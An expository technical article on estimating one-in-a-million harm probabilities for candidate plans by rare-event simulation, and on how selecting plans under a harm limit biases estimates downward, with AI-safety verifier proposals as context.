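# Choosing plans by estimated harm probability when the harm is a one-in-a-million event

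## Choosing a plan under a one-in-a-million harm limit

A harm limit is the maximum allowed probability that a plan leads to a specified harm. A planner estimates the harm probability of each candidate plan, usually by simulation, rejects every plan whose estimate is above the limit, and carries out the best remaining plan. When the limit is as low as one in a million, the estimates can be wrong by large factors, and a search over many plans tends to return one whose harm probability was underestimated. Simulation theory has a large literature on estimating rare events, and decision analysis has another on choosing by noisy estimates, but few authors treat the two together.

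### The decision rule

The planner starts with a list of candidate plans and a reward for each, a number for how well the plan does its job. It also has a world model, a simulator that generates one possible course of events under a given plan each time it runs. Over many runs, these courses appear in proportion to their modelled probability. The harm event is a set of such courses. For example, Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, define failure of a structure under load as some measure of its response crossing a threshold at any time during the simulated period.

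A plan's harm probability, p, is the true probability that the plan leads to the harm event under the world model. Nobody knows p. The planner has an estimate, written p̂, and a harm limit, L, and follows this rule:

*Among the plans with p̂ < L, take the one with the highest reward. If no plan passes, take none.*

The rule is meant to keep a plan's true harm probability p below the limit L, but the planner can only check the estimate p̂. Among plans that pass this check, the planner considers only reward, so a plan estimated at one in a billion has no advantage over one estimated just under the limit.

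A one-in-a-million limit has official precedent. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive used a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual as its guideline for where "broadly acceptable" risk begins. The limit in the rule above applies to each plan instead, so a planner that carries out a thousand plans a year, each right at the limit, has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm that year. The acceptable level for AI is less settled. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in its chapter on gaps.

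### Where the rule arises

In AI safety, the rule appears in proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the AI system's way of choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy qualifies if the number is in a permissible set. If the number is the probability of harm and the permissible set is everything below one in a million, this test is the feasibility check in the rule above.

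Ideally, the verifier would supply a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. At level 9, the verifier gives a bound that the true probability cannot exceed. At level 6, it samples inputs and would cover every possible one only if it ran forever. They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, but when no proof is available, their definition also allows an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that converges as computation grows. Most rare-event simulation falls into this weaker class.

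The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme along these lines. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple preferred a deployment test in which the share of unsafe trajectories stays at or below p% for every plausible starting condition. A revision widened the programme from sound bounds to estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided they incorporate adversarial training.

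The programme has since moved away from the gatekeeper. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of frontier AI. In a second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, moved £18m from fine-tuning AI models to mathematical tooling, and made cybersecurity the first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says a planned second round of cyber-physical projects will not go ahead. Those projects were the most likely to need harm probabilities for events in the physical world. Ammann still includes upper bounds on the probability of harm among the specifications she wants the tools to express. The programme runs to the end of 2027.

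Formal proof has advanced quickly for software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs apply to programs that the prover can inspect in full. They do not give the probability that a plan ends in harm in a random environment, and simulation is often the only available way to estimate it.

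Structural engineers have long used the same rule. In reliability-based design, they look for the cheapest design whose failure probability stays below a target. The design corresponds to the plan, and low cost to the reward. Beck and Zuev's typical examples are a bridge or building in future earthquakes and an aircraft in turbulence. Exact formulas are usually unavailable for such systems, and each simulated run may need a computationally demanding structural analysis.

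The same problem arises with language models because they are used so heavily. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces an average of one harmful output a day, though the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days have several. At a billion queries a day, the average is a thousand. Small tests can miss outputs this rare. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When they used greedy decoding to take the model's single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. When they took 10,000 random samples per request, 74% drew at least one.

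### The cost of simulating and counting

The simplest estimator is crude Monte Carlo: simulate the plan N times, count the runs that end in harm, and divide by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise equals p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/N. The useful measure of accuracy for a small probability is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, which comes to

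√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

In N runs with harm probability p, the expected number of harmful runs is Np, and the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful runs, which means about 100 million runs in total when the probability is one in a million.

| Runs, at p = one in a million | Expected harms | Relative error | Chance of seeing no harm |
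|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 10 million | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10% | practically zero |

If each run takes one second, 100 million runs take a little over three years of computing, and repeating them for 1,000 plans takes more than 3,000 years.

The second row of the table affects how to interpret a record with no failures. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, so long as conditions stay the same. This is correct, but the evidence is weak, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a record, and one that fails twice as often has a 14% chance. Beck and Zuev also give a Bayesian reading of crude Monte Carlo, which starts by treating every value of p as equally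 plausible. Under that reading, a million runs without harm give a 63% probability that p is below one in a million.

Crude Monte Carlo needs many runs, but Beck and Zuev stress that its accuracy does not depend on the number of random inputs or on the shape of the harm event. The formula for its relative error is the same whether harm can come about in one way or in fifty unrelated ways. Importance sampling, splitting and tail extrapolation can work with far fewer runs, but each relies on some assumption about which inputs lead to harm or how the probability of harm falls off.

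### The optimizer's curse

Even if a planner's noisy estimates are right on average, the noise does not cancel out over many decisions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, shows why with an example that Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one independently, with a normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, so it averages 0.85. The analyst therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, although each estimate was unbiased on its own.

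With ten options, the expected disappointment rises to 1.54 standard deviations, and it keeps rising more and more slowly as options are added. For a given number of options, it is greatest when their true values are equal. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it tends to be chosen without needing a lucky error in its estimate. This reduces the disappointment less than the original paper suggested. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that figure to a faulty simulation and replaced it with 0.54. The analyst is disappointed by that much on average despite picking the best option 73% of the time. Errors that all the options share matter less because they raise or lower every estimate together.

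For harm the sign reverses: the attractive estimates are the low ones. Ben-Haim gives a short proof of the curse for values, and the same steps work upside down. Let *a* be the plan with the lowest estimated harm and *b* the plan with the lowest true harm. Then

p̂ₐ − pₐ ≤ p̂ₐ − p_b ≤ p̂_b − p_b.

The first step holds because *b* has the lowest true harm, and the second holds because *a* has the lowest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or less. The plan with the lowest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as harmful as estimated.

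Under a harm limit, a planner chooses the most rewarding plan that passes, rather than the plan with the lowest estimate. The limit alone can bias the estimates of passing plans downward, even before the planner compares rewards. If a plan's possible estimates average p, those below the cutoff average at most p, and less than p if any fall above it. Underestimates are also the more serious error, because they can let through a plan the limit is meant to stop, while overestimates rule out good plans.

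### Chance, blind spots and wrong models

Smith and Winkler's example contains only chance error, which comes from the particular random numbers the analyst happened to draw. Crude Monte Carlo has only this kind of error, and more runs shrink it.

Faster samplers also introduce systematic error. A sampler that steers its runs towards harm may almost never reach some harmful outcomes, which then form a neglected region. Suppose a plan can cause harm through fire or flooding, and the sampler concentrates on fires. Its runs may agree closely with one another and still miss most of the harm. Running the sampler for longer stabilises its estimate for fires long before it produces a run with a flood.

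The world model can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect estimate of the harm probability within the model may not hold in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a billion or less to keep model error alone within a one-in-a-million limit. Few models of anything outside physics could be shown to be that accurate. Engineers handle part of the problem by treating uncertain parameters as further random inputs to the simulation, but this doesn't account for anything the model omits.

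The rest of the analysis assumes that the world model is correct, because sampling from a model cannot fix errors in it. "True harm probability" means the value that crude simulation would give with unlimited samples.

### A thousand plans, all over the limit

A single example can carry the numbers. A planner has 1,000 candidate plans and a harm limit of one in a million (10⁻⁶). Every plan has a true harm probability of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), ten times the limit, so the right decision is to take none of them. The planner does not know this. It has one estimate per plan, of the form

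p̂ = p × exp(σZ − σ²/2),

where Z is a standard normal random number, drawn separately for each plan, and σ sets the size of the error. This is a lognormal error: it multiplies the true value, so that an estimate can be several times too high or too low but never negative. That suits rare-event work, where people speak of being wrong "by a factor of ten". The term −σ²/2 makes the estimate unbiased.

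The relative error is √(exp(σ²) − 1), which is 53% for σ = 0.5, 131% for σ = 1 and 732% for σ = 2. The plans differ in reward, but reward is unrelated to the errors. The example also has no neglected regions, so anything that goes wrong comes from chance and selection.

Giving every plan the same harm probability copies the worst case in Smith and Winkler. A real list would normally include some plans that should pass, but the artificial list is useful because every acceptance is a mistake of known size. A plan passes only if its estimate falls below a tenth of the true value. With σ = 1, any particular plan is unlikely to pass, but at least one of the thousand almost certainly will.

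## How to estimate one plan's harm probability

Three methods can estimate a probability of one in a million without a hundred million runs. Importance sampling changes the random inputs so that harm becomes common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting proceeds in stages, copying the runs that come closest to harm at each stage. Tail extrapolation uses ordinary runs, most or all of them harmless, and extends the pattern of their outcomes to the point where harm begins. The methods can be compared by how many runs each needs to bring the relative error down to 10% when the true probability is one in a million.

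### Importance sampling

Each run of the world model starts from random inputs x, such as gusts of wind or component faults, with probability density f. Importance sampling draws the inputs from another density q, the proposal:

1. Draw N sets of inputs from q and simulate the plan on each.
2. Give every harmful run the importance weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x), and every harmless run zero.
3. Average these numbers over all N runs.

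In symbols, with 1_H(x) equal to 1 if the inputs x lead to harm and 0 otherwise,

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_H(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

Suppose a plan causes harm only if a certain valve fails, which happens once in a million runs. Under a proposal that makes the valve fail in half of all runs, each failure has weight 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Half the runs contribute that amount and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is one in a million. A hundred runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

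The estimate is unbiased because q cancels:

E_q[1_H w] = ∫ 1_H(x) (f(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx = ∫ 1_H(x) f(x) dx = p.

This holds for any proposal that can produce every harmful input that f can produce. The size of the error, however, depends heavily on the proposal:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × (E_q[1_H w²]/p² − 1).

The error is small when the harmful draws are frequent and have similar weights. When a few rare draws have very large weights, most batches don't include them, so the estimate is usually too low.

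Beck and Zuev show that the best possible proposal is the original density restricted to harmful inputs and rescaled, q₀(x) = 1_H(x) f(x)/p. Every draw from it is harmful and has weight exactly p, so a single draw gives the answer. Nobody can use it directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but practical proposals are designed to approximate it.

Importance sampling requires more access to the simulator than crude Monte Carlo does. The planner must be able to control the simulator's random inputs and compute their probability under both f and q. A simulator that generates its random numbers internally and reports only the outcome is unsuitable.

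### Exponential tilting

The most common way to build a proposal is exponential tilting, which multiplies the original density by e^(θx) and rescales it to integrate to one. For a normal distribution, tilting moves the mean without changing the variance. The usual choice is to move the mean to the most likely harmful input, which structural engineers call the design point.

Take a plan with one standard normal input that causes harm when the input exceeds c = 4.75. The harm probability is 1.02 in a million. Tilting gives a normal proposal with mean 4.75 and standard deviation 1, and a draw x has weight exp(−cx + c²/2). About half of all draws are now harmful. The formula for the second moment is

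E_q[1_H w²] = exp(c²) × P(Z > 2c),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing by p² gives 6.4, so the squared relative error is 5.4/N, and 540 draws bring the error down to 10%. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 100 million.

The gain depends on where the proposal's mean is placed. Beck and Zuev tested this on a randomly shaken version of the Lorenz system, a simple model of fluid convection, in which the unwanted event had a probability of about 0.34%. Crude simulation had a relative error of 17%. With a proposal centred on an arbitrary harmful point and its mirror image, the error was 132%. Using the most likely harmful point they had found, instead of an arbitrary one, reduced the error to 8.3%.

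### What "efficient" means

Theorists compare proposals by letting the event become ever rarer and following Z = 1_H w, the contribution of a single draw. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, set out the two usual criteria:

- An estimator has *bounded relative error* if E[Z²]/p² stays below some fixed number as p goes to zero. A fixed number of draws is then enough however rare the event.
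- It is *logarithmically efficient*, or asymptotically optimal, if log E[Z²]/log p tends to 2. The ratio E[Z²]/p² may then grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p.

Crude Monte Carlo fails both tests, because E[Z²] equals p and the limit is 1. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. In the example above, E[Z²]/p² is roughly 1.25c for large c, so doubling the threshold to 9.5 standard deviations, where the probability is about one in 10²¹, roughly doubles the number of draws needed, to 1,100.

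Logarithmic efficiency describes a limit, so a method can have it and still need many draws at one in a million. In *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) study an event that occurs only if d independent normal inputs all exceed the same threshold. The method is logarithmically efficient for any fixed d, but its ratio E[Z²]/p² is the one-input ratio raised to the power d. If we adjust the threshold to keep the total probability at one in a million, their formula gives 540 draws for one input, about 20,000 for five and about 310,000 for ten. With ten inputs, only one shifted draw in 1,024 is harmful.

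Even with a single input, shifting the mean wastes most of the draws. In the normal example, half the draws miss the harmful region, and most of the others land too deep inside it to contribute much, because the weight falls by a factor of more than 100 within one standard deviation beyond the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem occurs for all smooth events with one most likely point. The relative error grows with the square root of the distance to harm, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

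They offer two remedies. One is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that they compute from the same draws. They apply the same estimator to a simplified harmful region with a quadratic boundary and subtract the error that the two estimates share, which keeps the relative error bounded. The other is a better proposal, which replaces the normal distribution with an exponential one in the direction leading into the harmful region and adjusts the spread in the other directions to the curvature of the boundary. Its relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer. Both proofs apply to versions of the estimators that leave out extreme draws.

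In the one-input example, the new proposal adds an exponential random number with mean 1/4.75 to 4.75. Every draw is harmful and the weights are nearly equal, so an estimate from a single draw has a relative error of about 8%.

The gains are smaller on realistic problems. Li and colleagues tested their methods on a model of shallow-water waves with 2,000 random inputs, using 10,000 draws per estimate. For a wave height with a probability of about 1.2 in ten million, shifting the mean gave a relative error of 6.6%, and their best combination of methods gave 2.3%, so the combination needs about a ninth as many draws for the same accuracy. The much larger gains came at probabilities near 10⁻¹⁵⁴, which a planner with a one-in-a-million limit doesn't need to estimate.

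These methods also need gradients of the simulator, a smooth boundary between harm and safety, and a single harmful point that dominates the rest. Li and colleagues concede that the last condition is hard to verify when there are many inputs, and that shifting to the wrong point can be worse than crude simulation. If the harmful set has several separate regions, the proposal has to mix tilts, one for each region. Bai, Huang and colleagues use integer programming to find the necessary points when a random forest or a piecewise linear neural network defines the harmful set, but this requires full access to the model.

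### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method fits a proposal to simulated data. The planner picks a family of distributions q_v, for example normal distributions with adjustable mean and variance, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal q₀. "Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, E_q₀[ln(q₀/q_v)]. Only one part of this expression depends on v, so the task is to find the v that maximises

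E_f[1_H(x) ln q_v(x)].

This is maximum likelihood estimation applied to the harmful inputs, with importance weights if the inputs came from another proposal distribution. For a normal family, the solution is the weighted mean and variance of the harmful inputs.

The difficulty is getting harmful draws to fit. The usual solution, which *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes, is to approach harm through a series of easier events:

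1. Simulate from the current proposal and score each run by how close it came to harm.
2. Treat the worst runs, say the worst tenth, as if they were harmful, and refit the proposal to them.
3. Repeat with the new proposal until the cutoff reaches actual harm.
4. Draw a new batch from the final proposal and compute the weighted average.

The family must have densities that the planner can evaluate and sample from, as *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) notes. These don't have to be textbook distributions. For example, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy objective to choose the settings of a modified language model, including how strongly to steer it towards harmful text. They can score a new setting on existing samples, without generating text from it.

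A close fit in this sense does not guarantee a small error. In the normal-tail example, the best-fitting normal proposal has mean 4.95 and standard deviation 0.19, since harmful inputs cluster just above the threshold. Its density falls off much faster than the original density, so the weights grow without limit far beyond the threshold, and the variance of the estimate is infinite. Li and colleagues derive this result for normal tails in general. In their repeated simulations of a two-variable system, a cross-entropy sampler looked accurate most of the time but occasionally produced very large errors. In the one-input example, fitting only the mean and keeping the standard deviation at 1 solves the problem and brings the required number of draws back to about 540.

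Recent variants are designed to provide such protection. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, mix a light-tailed distribution with a heavy-tailed one so that distant draws do not get enormous weights. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes the general point that minimising the divergence in either direction does not ensure a safe proposal.

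### Splitting

Splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates this with coin tosses: a long run of heads is rare, but each further head has probability one half. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million. For a plan, the steps are nested events E₁, E₂, …, E_L, each harder to reach than the one before, with harm itself as the last:

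p = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(E_L | E_{L−1}).

To define the steps, the planner needs a splitting score, a number for each run that rises as the run gets closer to harm. For a vehicle, it might be the negative of the smallest distance to a pedestrian. Subset simulation, the version that engineers use most, then works as follows:

1. Simulate the plan N times with ordinary random inputs and rank the runs by score.
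2. Set the first level so that a tenth of the runs lie above it. These are the survivors.
3. Copy the survivors and alter the copies at random, keeping every run above the level, until there are N runs again.
4. Set a new level at the top tenth of these runs and repeat, stopping once at least a tenth of the runs end in harm.
5. Multiply the fractions. With L stages, the estimate is 0.1^(L−1) times the share of harmful runs in the last stage.

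The runs determine the levels, so the planner does not have to choose them in advance. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats "subset simulation" and "adaptive multilevel splitting" as two names for the same method.

Step 3 needs care because the altered copies should follow the original distribution of inputs, restricted to runs above the current level. Subset simulation does this with Markov chain moves. The algorithm nudges each random input of a surviving run and accepts each nudge with a probability that depends on how likely the new value is compared with the old one. It then simulates the plan on the resulting inputs. If the score is still above the level, the algorithm adds the new run to the sample. Otherwise, it counts the old run again.

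For plans that unfold over time, an alternative is to go back to the moment when a run first crossed the level and simulate the rest again with new random numbers. This saves computing time, but the simulator must be able to restart from the middle of a run. Beck and Zuev point out that a restarted run also keeps the original run's values for any uncertain parameters, such as the stiffness of a beam, so restarting cannot explore other values. In their Lorenz example, the restart version returned zero for the shortest time spans, while the Markov chain version still gave an estimate.

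The number of runs needed is easiest to calculate in an ideal case with six fixed levels, each with a conditional probability of one in ten, and N independent runs per level. Each fraction has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N. For small errors, the squared relative errors of independent factors add up, which gives 54/N for the product. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 runs per level. Since a tenth of the runs at each later level are survivors that need no new simulation, the total is about 30,000 simulations.

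Real copies resemble their parents, so they contain less information than independent runs. Beck and Zuev's formula for well-tuned Markov chains multiplies the squared error by about four, which raises the total to 130,000 runs, still nearly 800 times fewer than crude simulation needs. The total would be about 780,000 in the worst case their formula allows, where errors at different levels strongly reinforce one another, but they report that experiments support the lower figure. The size of the nudges has to be tuned because very small nudges barely change the copies, while very large ones mostly fail and leave duplicates.

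The planner can use splitting without knowing where harm lies or computing importance weights, but the method depends on the score. If one route to harm keeps a low score until just before the harm occurs, the early levels discard the runs on that route.

### Removing one run at a time

Instead of discarding nine tenths of the runs at each level, the last-particle version removes only the run with the lowest score and replaces it with a new run that scores higher than the removed one. It repeats this until every run ends in harm. ("Particle" is the usual name for a run in this literature.)

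With N particles, each removal cuts the remaining probability by a factor of about 1 − 1/N, so after J removals the estimate is

p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^J.

If the replacements are independent draws from the correct distribution, J follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). This is because −ln P(score > s), computed for each particle's score s, has an exponential distribution. The lowest of N such values rises by an average of 1/N with each removal, and harm begins when it reaches ln(1/p). The estimate is unbiased, and its squared relative error is exactly p^(−1/N) − 1, or roughly ln(1/p)/N.

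For a probability p of one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8. A relative error of 10% then takes about 1,390 particles and 19,200 removals, or a little over 20,000 simulated runs in total. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate stays unbiased if the algorithm removes any fixed number of particles at a time, and that removing one at a time is best for both variance and computation when N is large. The work is easy to share among computers. According to *Moving Particles* (2014), the total number of removals from several independent runs of the algorithm also follows a Poisson distribution, so ten small runs are as informative as one with ten times as many particles.

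All these results assume perfect replacements. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption "a severe limitation" in practice, because Markov chain moves only approximate the correct distribution. The moves introduce some bias and make the particles resemble one another. Both effects vanish only as the number of moves per replacement grows.

### Tail extrapolation

Tail extrapolation also uses a score, but it doesn't require control over the simulator. The planner runs the plan normally, records the scores, fits a curve to them and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a score exceeds c, the value at which harm begins. The scores can also come from recorded data instead of simulations. The main assumption is the choice of curve.

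The simplest choice is a normal distribution. With sample mean m and standard deviation s, the estimate is P(Z > (c − m)/s). If the scores are normal and c lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, about 30,000 runs give a relative error of 10%, even though most samples of that size contain no harmful run.

To fit a Gumbel distribution, the planner divides the runs into blocks of size b, keeps only the highest score in each block, and fits the distribution function exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)) to these maxima. For large c, the probability that a single run scores above c is then about exp(−(c − μ)/β)/b, so its logarithm falls linearly as c rises.

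A generalized Pareto fit uses every score above some high threshold u. If k of n runs exceed u, the estimate is

p̂ = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(c − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is a scale and ξ a shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail that falls like a power of the score. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exponential. A negative ξ gives a tail with an end point, and if c lies beyond it, the estimated harm probability is exactly zero.

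Extreme value theory justifies using these curves. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a non-trivial distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to a single three-parameter family, which includes the Gumbel. Under the same condition, the excesses over a high threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution (the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem). Most textbook continuous distributions meet the condition.

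Both theorems are limit results, and the planner can't use them to determine how high the threshold must be. They also guarantee only a small absolute error in the fitted curve, but checking a plan against a maximum harm probability requires a small relative error far beyond the data. In the normal-tail example, an exponential curve matched perfectly to the worst 1% of outcomes gives a harm probability of 7.8 in a million instead of 1.02. The theorems also don't help if harm comes from a mechanism that isn't reflected in the ordinary scores.

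Fitting the parameters also adds noise. *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020) considers tests that reveal only whether a specimen broke at a given load. Over 1,000 simulated experiments, maximum likelihood gave widely scattered estimates of the extreme quantiles of a generalized Pareto distribution, and three other fitting criteria did little better. This case is harder than fitting to full scores, because yes-or-no data contain less information.

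When harm depends on several variables at once, the planner can extrapolate the logarithm of the probability directly. *Approximation and estimation of very small probabilities of multivariate extreme events* (2015) assumes that log-probabilities scale in a regular way far from the centre. The planner stretches the data on a suitable scale and counts how many stretched points fall in the harmful region. With a stretch factor of two, if one in a thousand do, the estimate for the original data is one in a million. The theory guarantees only that the ratio of the estimated log-probability to the true log-probability approaches one. At one in a million, a 10% error in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of four.

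### Needs, costs and errors compared

The costs below all refer to a true probability of one in a million, but each assumes an example that suits the method.

| Method | What the planner needs | Runs for 10% relative error | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | A simulator | 100 million | Too few harmful runs |
| Importance sampling, shifted mean | Control over the inputs, their probabilities, and the likeliest harmful input | 540 with one input; 310,000 with ten | A few draws with very large weights |
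| Subset simulation | A splitting score, and inputs it can alter or runs it can restart | 30,000 ideally; 130,000 with Markov chain moves | Copies that are too similar; a score that misses a route to harm |
| Last-particle splitting | The same as subset simulation | 20,000 ideally | The same as subset simulation |
| Normal tail fit | Scores from ordinary runs | 30,000 if the scores are normal | The wrong tail shape |

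At one second per run, estimating 1,000 plans to this accuracy takes about six days with the 540-draw sampler and about four years with subset simulation. Cutting subset simulation to roughly 750 runs per plan would reduce the total to nine days, but by Beck and Zuev's formula the relative error would be about 131%, the same as in the thousand-plan example with σ = 1.

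## Why a single estimate usually comes out too low

An unbiased estimate of a small probability is usually too low. Estimates cannot fall below zero but can be many times too high, so a few very large ones can balance many small ones. In the thousand-plan example with σ = 1, 69% of estimates fall below the true value, and the median estimate is 61% of the true value. With σ = 2, 84% fall below, and the median is 14% of the true value.

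In importance sampling, very large estimates come from rare, heavily weighted draws that most batches miss. A batch that misses them may show no sign of a problem.

### Harm in two regions

Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million probability of causing harm, and the harm can happen in two equally likely ways, region A and region B. Half of the proposal's draws land in region A, one in 100,000 lands in region B, and the rest are harmless. For simplicity, all draws within a region have the same weight.

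| Region | Original probability | Share of draws | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000001 |
| B | 0.5 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 |

A draw from B weighs 50,000 times as much as a draw from A. The planner takes 10,000 draws. About 5,000 of them land in A and together contribute 0.5 in a million to the estimate. The expected number of draws from B is 0.1, and each one adds 5 in a million. The possible results are:

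- No draw from B (90.5% of batches): the estimate is about 0.5 in a million.
- One draw from B (9.0%): the estimate is about 5.5 in a million.
- Two or more draws from B (0.5%): the estimate is at least 10.5 in a million.

The average over all batches is exactly one in a million, yet no batch gives an estimate close to that.

The planner would normally judge the error from the spread of the draws. In a batch without B, half the draws contribute one in a million and half contribute nothing, so the apparent relative error is 1%, but the true relative error is 158%, almost all of it due to B. In a batch with one draw from B, that draw supplies 91% of the estimate and raises the apparent relative error to 91%. Because the low estimates look precise and the high ones look noisy, a planner who reruns only the noisy ones will usually replace them with low estimates.

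More draws help, but only once they are numerous enough to reach B.

| Draws | Batches that miss B | Apparent relative error in those batches | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 3% | 500% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 158% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 16% |

It takes 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one draw from B, and 2.5 million to reach a true relative error of 10%. Crude Monte Carlo needs 40 times as many draws to reach the same error, so the proposal is still an improvement for a planner who knows how many draws to take.

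Because of this error, a plan can pass a harm limit that it actually exceeds. If both regions were 1.9 times as likely, the plan would be well over a limit of one in a million, but about 90% of batches of 10,000 draws would give an estimate of 0.95 in a million, and the plan would pass. Plans with more of their harm in B would pass even more easily.

Proposals from standard theory can have the same flaw. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) describes proposals based on large deviations theory, the mathematics of how fast rare probabilities shrink, that did much worse than ordinary Monte Carlo because rare points had very large weights. The instability may not show up until the sampler has produced an enormous number of draws.

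### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a general rule for the number of draws. It compares the proposal q with the ideal proposal q₀, which produces only harmful inputs. Let ρ(x) = q₀(x)/q(x), which for a harmful input is its importance weight divided by p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method minimises, also called the relative entropy, is then the average of ln ρ over harmful inputs:

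D = E_q₀[ln ρ(x)].

The rule is that importance sampling needs about e^D draws.

The theorem behind the rule has two parts, with all probabilities on the right-hand side taken over harmful inputs drawn from q₀. If the number of draws is N = e^(D+t) for some t ≥ 0, the average size of the relative error has an upper bound:

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ρ > D + t/2).

If the number of draws is only N = e^(D−t), the estimate is unlikely to reach even a fraction 1 − δ of the true value:

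P(p̂ ≥ (1 − δ)p) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(ln ρ ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The second bound explains why small samples give low estimates rather than merely scattered ones. It takes three steps:

1. The average of ρ over draws from the proposal is at most one, so at most a fraction 1/a of draws can have ρ above a.
2. Set a = e^(D−t/2). With e^(D−t) draws, the chance that any of them has ρ above a is at most e^(−t/2).
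3. Without those draws, the expected estimate includes only the harm with ln ρ below D − t/2. If that is a small share of all harm, the estimate is very probably too low.

Both bounds are useful only if ln ρ stays close to its average D for most harmful inputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis measure this closeness by s, how far ln ρ typically falls from D. The required number of draws lies between e^(D−O(s)) and e^(D+O(s)), where O(s) means a moderate multiple of s.

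The condition holds reasonably well in the example with one normal input and a proposal centred on the threshold, where D is 1.6 and the standard deviation of ln ρ is 0.9. Estimates begin to have the right size at around e^D draws, which is about five here. The relative error is still roughly 100% at that point, and reducing it to 10% takes 540 draws.

The condition fails in the two-region example. Half of the harm has ρ = 1 (ln ρ = 0) and half has ρ = 50,000 (ln ρ = 10.8). The average of ln ρ is 5.4, although no harmful input has a value near that. The rule gives e^5.4, or about 220 draws, which leaves the planner with a 99.8% chance of missing B. Seeing B once takes about 100,000 draws on average.

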